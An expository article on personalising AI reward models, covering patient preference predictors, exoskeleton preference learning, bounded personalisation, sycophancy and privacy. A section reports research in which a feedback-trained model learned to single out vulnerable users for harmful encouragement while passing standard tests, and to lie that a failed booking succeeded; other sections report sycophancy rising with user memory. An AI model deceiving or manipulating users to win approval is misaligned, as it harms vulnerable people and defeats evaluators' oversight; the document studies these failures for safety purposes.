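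The training material could include emails, social media posts, health records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires S filled in while well. Developers could give the medically relevant material more weight by repeating it during training. One variant starts from a model already trained on population surveys, which would work like partial pooling. The model would also estimate how certain S was and how she would want others to decide for her.

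#### Objections about autonomy and consent

Critics of the population version argue that accuracy is not enough. In its strongest form, their objection is that a decision on S's behalf should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered herself, which excludes the preferences of other young women. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version, which draws on S's own words and choices, partly to meet this objection.

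Using those words creates a consent problem, because by the time doctors need the predictor, S can no longer agree to let it read her emails. Earp and colleagues would ideally get her permission beforehand and otherwise ask her surrogate. But a surrogate who gives permission is again guessing what she would have wanted. Some people may also want a fallible spouse to decide for them rather than an accurate computer, and their treatment preferences wouldn't reveal that.

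*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) credits Ballantyne and Style with the idea of using the predictor to draft an advance directive, a written statement of the treatment someone would want. This avoids much of the difficulty because the person could correct the draft while still able to decide. The prediction would be a starting point, as the average weights are for a new user of a reward model, and the person would have the final say.

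#### Objections about accuracy

Critics also doubt that language models are reliable enough. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's response, and models sometimes give contradictory answers. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that people are sensitive to wording too and that a predictor must be compared with the relatives it would assist.

Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would want are hard to test, because the patient can't confirm them and one who recovers may have changed. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical emergencies and see whether a model or a relative better predicts their answers. But those answers may go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If that rate applied to a single yes-or-no question, a perfect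 record of someone's earlier answer would match their present wish only about 70% of the time.

Training on hospital records brings a different risk, because the recorded decisions may not be the ones patients wanted. In a post for the BMJ, members of a project to predict decisions about resuscitation describe being unsure whether to predict the recorded instruction or the one the patient would have wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which recorded orders matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, so a model that reproduced those orders perfectly would be a poor guide to those preferences.

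#### Tests so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., September 2025) presented the first working predictor of patient preferences. The study used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a personalised model used more detail about the individual's preferences.

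All three models, including one that knew only a person's demographic group, predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6%. How good that is depends on how the answers were split. If 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, for instance, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 65% accurate.

The 2024 proposal envisaged fine-tuning a language model on each person's writing, but Starke and colleagues did not do this. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues reported that they were still working on a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences in other areas. They put its accuracy at about 85%, which they describe as approaching the consistency with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

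The medical evidence on language models is more limited. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* simulated patients in 50 scenarios, each with five value profiles in formats ranging from numerical rankings to free text. Three experts rated the medical plausibility of the models' recommendations at an average of 3.92 out of 5. A medically plausible recommendation may still differ from what a particular patient would choose, and the study had no real patients' wishes for comparison.

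### The medical setting as context

A system that knows a patient's values can still make a bad recommendation if it misunderstands the patient's situation. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls this a contextual error, a recommendation that looks right based on the medical record but ignores something important about the patient or the place of treatment.

Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who goes to an emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response, a reminder to book the appointment, would fail if the patient lives far from the clinic, lacks childcare or can't take time off work, even if the patient and the doctor want exactly the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring symptoms at home through a chatbot that reports to the medical team.

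In this case, the setting changes the outcomes of each action, which belong to the shared part of the calculation. The same is true of preventive tuberculosis treatment for people with HIV, because its benefit depends on how common tuberculosis is locally. In other cases, the setting changes what makes a response good. For example, a summary for a specialist and one for a patient should differ in vocabulary and detail even when the facts are the same.

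Li and colleagues argue for a single model that adjusts to the specialty, region and reader when it is used, without retraining for each hospital. They say age or ancestry should alter a risk score when there is a clinical reason, but warn that a model can also learn differences between groups that merely reflect biased data. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test whether one adaptable model would make fewer contextual errors than several local ones.

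### Separate, pooled and linked models for one person

Baek, Park and Kim (2026) compare these options directly in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, a study of wearable robots that assist movement. They investigated whether a person's preferences in one condition help predict their preferences in another. Nine healthy adults took part. Six wore an ankle device while walking at three speeds, and six wore an elbow device while lifting weights under five combinations of load and prior exercise; three people did both.

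Each setting of the device varied how strongly it helped and when. After trying one, participants rated it unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compared it with the previous setting. They tried 101 settings at each walking speed. In each lifting condition they made 26 trials of 25 settings, because the last trial repeated the first setting. The researchers then fitted three kinds of model to each person's answers:

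- A *separate* model for each condition used only the answers from that condition.
- A *pooled* model used all the person's answers and ignored the condition.
- A *linked* model used all the answers but let preferences vary gradually between conditions.

The linked model expects a setting to have similar scores in similar conditions. For conditions c and c′, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the strength of the expected correlation is

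exp(−½ ((c − c′)/ℓ)²)

where ℓ controls how quickly it fades. With ℓ = 0.5, the value used in the researchers' simulations, the correlation is 0.88 between conditions a quarter of the range apart and 0.14 between the two extremes. A very large ℓ would make this model behave like the pooled one, and a very small ℓ would make it behave like the separate ones.

The table shows results when each model had answers about only five settings per condition. The first measure is the correlation between the model's scores and those of a reference model fitted to all the person's answers in that condition. The second is the error in predicting comparisons left out of training. Lower is better, and a model that gave all three possible answers (either setting or a tie) equal probability would score 1.10.

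| | Separate | Pooled | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle, correlation with reference | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Elbow, correlation with reference | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Ankle, prediction error | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Elbow, prediction error | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The linked model performed best on three of the four measures. Separate models would have needed about eight settings per condition for the ankle device, and about six for the elbow device, to match the correlation that the linked model achieved with five. But the pooled model predicted the elbow comparisons slightly better than the linked model, and none of the three models predicted those comparisons much better than assigning equal probabilities would.

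The linked model's lead over separate models shrank with more data, as expected from the pooling trade-off. For the elbow device, the linked model correlated less well with the reference than separate models did once there were 16 or more settings per condition. This measure is biased towards separate models at that point, because the reference was itself a separate model and 20 settings make up 77% of the 26 trials it was fitted to. The linked model still predicted the left-out comparisons better than separate models.

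In simulations where preferences changed smoothly between conditions, the linked model's average correlation with the true scores was 0.12 higher than that of separate models. When preferences in each condition were unrelated, it was 0.12 lower, because the linked model applied preferences from one condition to others where they didn't hold. It still beat the pooled model in both cases. Tracking which condition an answer came from was therefore useful in both cases, but sharing information between conditions helped only when they were sufficiently alike.

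The human participants' preferences changed fairly smoothly. Closer conditions had more similar reference scores for all six people in each experiment, although the trend was nearly flat for one of them. As walking speed rose, participants tended to prefer stronger help earlier in the stride.

Baek and colleagues analysed recorded answers and didn't use the linked model to choose settings while people wore the devices. The method also relies on conditions with a natural distance between them. A walking speed of 1.25 metres per second is halfway between 1.00 and 1.50, but there is no obvious scale for a court letter, a recipe and a message to a friend. A chatbot would have to learn one, perhaps from the similarity of users' prompts.

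## Safety and fairness costs of learning from each user separately

In the exoskeleton study, each wearer was the best judge of a setting, and a bad setting inconvenienced nobody else. A chatbot user, however, may approve of an answer that is false, that endangers someone else or that they will later regret, and a reward model fitted to that user's choices will score such answers highly. A developer who personalises a reward model therefore has to decide which parts of the reward should stay the same for everyone.

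A personalised reward model can freely adapt tone, length and level of detail to each user. It shouldn't adapt facts, because a patient's dislike of blood tests doesn't change their risk of a stroke. Limits on harm to other people shouldn't vary either, since the user who likes the answer isn't the one it hurts. It is harder to decide whether limits on harm to the user should vary, because respecting people's choices includes letting them make some bad ones.

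It also matters how the fixed part enters the reward. Suppose a developer subtracts 5 points from every user's personal score for a dangerous answer. A user who always picks the dangerous answer can outweigh that penalty, because under the Bradley–Terry model perfectly consistent choices imply an unlimited gap in scores. A constraint is safer. It removes dangerous answers first and ranks only the rest by personal score:

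choose the response y in A(x) with the highest r(x,y,u)

A(x) is the set of permitted responses to prompt x, and feedback from user u cannot enlarge it. This limit protects people only as well as the developer can tell which responses belong in A(x), and someone has to choose the rule for what is permitted.

### Personalisation within bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to divide up that decision. They expected chatbots to adapt to each user's style, knowledge and values, and they listed the benefits and risks for people, with many of the benefits carrying a corresponding risk.

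| Possible benefit | Matching risk |
|---|---|
| Users need fewer prompts to get what they want | Users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Answers are more useful | Users rely on the system too much, or hear their own biases repeated |
| Users feel understood | Users form unhealthy attachments and reveal private information |
| The system adapts to people whom current models serve badly | People who can't afford or reach the system fall further behind |
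| More value systems are represented | Society splits into echo chambers |

Kirk and colleagues drew these risks mainly from research on recommender systems, social media and earlier language software. They call much of their work informed speculation. Their remedy has three tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable restrictions | The law; the company that provides the model must enforce them | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
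| Optional restrictions and requirements | The model provider, or a company building an application on the model | Several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis |
| Tailored requirements | The user | A sarcastic tone |

A rule in a lower tier can't override one in a higher tier. If the model provider forbids advice on making bombs, neither an application company nor a user can allow it.

The opposing worry is that whoever sets the bounds imposes one group's values on everyone else. Kirk and colleagues make a similar complaint about ordinary RLHF, which they call a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%. But their own framework gives the most power to the model provider, whose restrictions apply to every downstream application and user. For instance, they suggest that a chatbot might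 express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, but those limits are themselves a political position. They also leave open which principles should be used to assign rules to tiers.

Tying the first tier to national law doesn't fully answer the objection, because some countries' laws forbid criticism of the government. In the five-country survey, most participants' values fell outside the range of the models' values, so the companies' sense of what is normal may be far from that of many users. Still, bounded personalisation imposes less than a shared reward model with no personalisation, which applies a single ranking to everything, including tone and length. The objection is weakest when the bounds cover only a few serious harms.

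### Models that manipulate a few users

An early result suggests that developers cannot rely on users' ratings to reveal harm that the bounds missed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated them as the user would, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

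In one setting, users discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. A short background text in the prompt hinted that the users in this minority were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The same happened when the background text distinguished the minority in ways other than hinting at gullibility.

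Williams and colleagues trained one model for all users, with no user-specific parameters, but each user's rating and background were enough to make the reward personal. The researchers expect models fitted to individual users to make the problem worse. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer.

This behaviour is hard to see in averages partly because vulnerable users are a small share of the total. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations with ordinary users and 90% of those with the vulnerable 2%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.8%. In a test of 100 conversations, about three would be harmful, compared with one for a safe model, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

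A larger test would fix the dilution, but it would still miss the behaviour if its prompts lacked the cues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. They compare this model to one with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

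Splitting the ratings by group wouldn't expose the harm either. The manipulated users are satisfied, so by their own ratings they are among the best served. Training for the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, would therefore prioritise other groups. To detect the harm, someone has to judge the conversations by a standard other than the user's approval.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a language model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, the model trained without this filter learned to lie that the booking had gone through, while the model trained with it talked users out of the trip instead.

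This experiment shows that if a small group of users rewards harmful advice, ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit them. Because all the users were simulated and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would reward such advice.

### Sycophancy and user memory

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, is a milder and more common form of the same problem. Most tests of it use a single prompt with no information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's history with a user affects sycophancy. Thirty-eight American students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks.

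The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. In all ten, users had blamed the person who posted. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that this person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student distilled from those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

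| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Memory profiles had by far the largest effect on the first three models, although they contained less information than the conversations. Jain and colleagues paired the profile with an instruction to personalise, which they suggest may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Long text also raised sycophancy even when it consisted of unrelated conversations, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to exclude the many contexts that made it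 produce gibberish.

Access to a user's history does not always make a model more sycophantic, since it did not do so for GPT-5.1. That model still sided with the user in 41% of cases where the forum hadn't, so its sycophancy had another cause. Commercial products build their memories differently from the simple method in this study, and their effect on sycophancy could be larger or smaller.

Jain and colleagues also tested political explanations, asking the students to rate on a four-point scale how closely each one matched their views. A history alone made no significant difference for the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. But explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer those views. A very accurate inference raised the rating by a quarter to half a point compared with none. Whether this is a drawback is debatable. A conservative student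 may reasonably want an explanation that starts from conservative concerns, but would be poorly served by one that left out the main objections.

### How preference data produce sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines prompts that reveal a false belief, which a response can either endorse or correct. If annotators tend to choose endorsements, the reward model learns to score them higher, and training then makes them more common.

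The simplest case has one score for all endorsements and another for all corrections. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(κ × gap)

The gap is the endorsement's lead in score, and κ measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model endorses the false belief 30% of the time and annotators pick the endorsement in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. After training with κ = 1, the model endorses the belief 41% of the time. With κ = 4, the rate is 75%, so a slight preference among annotators can cause a large change in the model's behaviour.

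In general, scores vary within each kind of response. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy then rises exactly when endorsement is positively correlated with e^(κ × score) across the original model's responses. When κ is large, a few endorsements with very high scores can dominate this correlation, so sycophancy can rise even if the average correction scores higher than the average endorsement. Training changes the rate of sycophancy very little when the original model almost always gives the same kind of response. If it endorsed the belief in only 1 of 1,000 responses, training with κ = 4 and the same gap would raise that to about 7.

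Their analysis is about one reward model for everyone, but the same formula shows what personalisation would do. In the table, κ is still 1 and the original rate is still 30%, but a separate gap is fitted to each of three invented users.

| How often the user picks the endorsement | Gap in score | Endorsements after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 16% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 79% |

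Personalisation gives the user who values correction more of it than a shared model would, but it concentrates sycophancy among the people who reward it. The user who most enjoys agreement, and may most need correcting, gets the least correction, in only 21% of answers.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favour agreement, and that such rewards changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. As a remedy, they penalise agreement in the reward by the smallest amount that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the simple example, the penalty per endorsement is 0.49 for the shared model and 2.20 for the third user. This remedy requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

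### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The same problem appeared in a deployed system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

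The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

The tests before release missed the update's sycophancy, much as Williams and colleagues' results would suggest. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. OpenAI has since said this decision was wrong and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

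The new signal pooled ratings from many users, and the result was one default model for all of them. The case is therefore better evidence that users' approval makes a poor target, pooled or not, than for the warning about personalisation that some people draw from it. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. As part of its response, the company promised more ways to personalise the model, arguing that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Choosing a personality from a menu is a considered decision, so it is probably a safer guide to what someone wants than a rating given just after the model has complimented them.

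### Fairness to minorities and to new users

A shared reward model can be unfair to minorities by overriding their preferences, as it did with Karl and the low-income students in the earlier examples. A personalised model can represent those preferences, but it is unfair to the users who give it the least data, because it learns the least about them.

The pooling sketch shows how much this depends on the method. The table gives the expected squared error in the estimate of a user's taste when that taste lies two standard deviations from the average, with σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05 as before.

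| Method | After 1 comparison | After 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate model | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Partial pooling | 0.18 | 0.01 |

For an unusual user with a single comparison, a separate model is five times worse than the shared one. Partial pooling doesn't harm that user but barely helps, while an equally unusual user with 100 comparisons gets an accurate model. The fairness objection is therefore strongest against methods that learn each user from scratch. Against partial pooling, the objection is that the benefits are unequal because they go to the people who use the system most. Even a well-designed method can leave some users worse off than the shared model would. On PRISM, Nam and colleagues' personalised model did worse than the ordinary shared model for new participants.

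Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that the benefits of personalisation will probably go only to people who can afford the service and have internet access, though they offer no measurements. They also warn that minority groups could have to do the unpaid work of correcting the system until it suits them.

A developer can spare new users that work by guessing their tastes from their age, nationality or other characteristics. Kirk and colleagues call this profiling, since it puts people in categories they didn't choose. Someone whose tastes differ from their demographic group's is then overridden again, this time by the group's average. Starting everyone from the same default avoids this. If a developer does use groups, letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them would reduce the harm.

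### Privacy and federated training

All these methods need a record of what each person chose, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal a person's health, finances or beliefs. Storing only a few weights per user exposes less than storing the conversations, though the weights still describe the person. Kirk and colleagues also ask how people could enforce a legal right to be forgotten once a large network has trained on their data.

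One response is federated training, which keeps people's choices on their own devices and sends only parameter updates to a central server. In *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) applied this to personalised reward models, comparing a single shared starting model with several, each for a group of users with similar preferences. After enough further training on each user's own data, the single starting model produced the most accurate personalised models, including when the groups differed in size, so the server did not need to group users in this setting.

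Keeping the choices on the device doesn't make them fully private, because parameter updates can reveal something about the data used to compute them. And if the chatbot runs in a data centre, the user's requests still have to be sent there.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current attempt to combine adaptation with fixed limits. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version, which aims for models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This is close to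 the three tiers, except that one company writes the top tier.

Within the boundaries, OpenAI leaves much to the user. It removed most of its detailed rules on style, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on users' preferences. New guidance covers memories and past conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. The absolute prohibitions, which Mowshowitz calls red lines, haven't changed.

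The new version also addresses the gap between what users approve of immediately and what they would prefer on reflection. OpenAI warns equally against models that aim for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it, but the decision remains theirs. This allows the model to disagree with users who would reward agreement, without overruling them.

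The worry about who sets the bounds applies here too, because someone must decide what counts as a style that users may change and what counts as a fixed value, and that decision is a use of power. OpenAI retired "love humanity" and "be curious" as style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that neither is merely a matter of style. Mowshowitz also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

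The Spec can affect training directly, since OpenAI listed agreement with it among the factors in its reward signals in 2025. That makes it a shared part of the reward, alongside the parts that depend on what users like. It is uncertain how well this combination works, since OpenAI acknowledges, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
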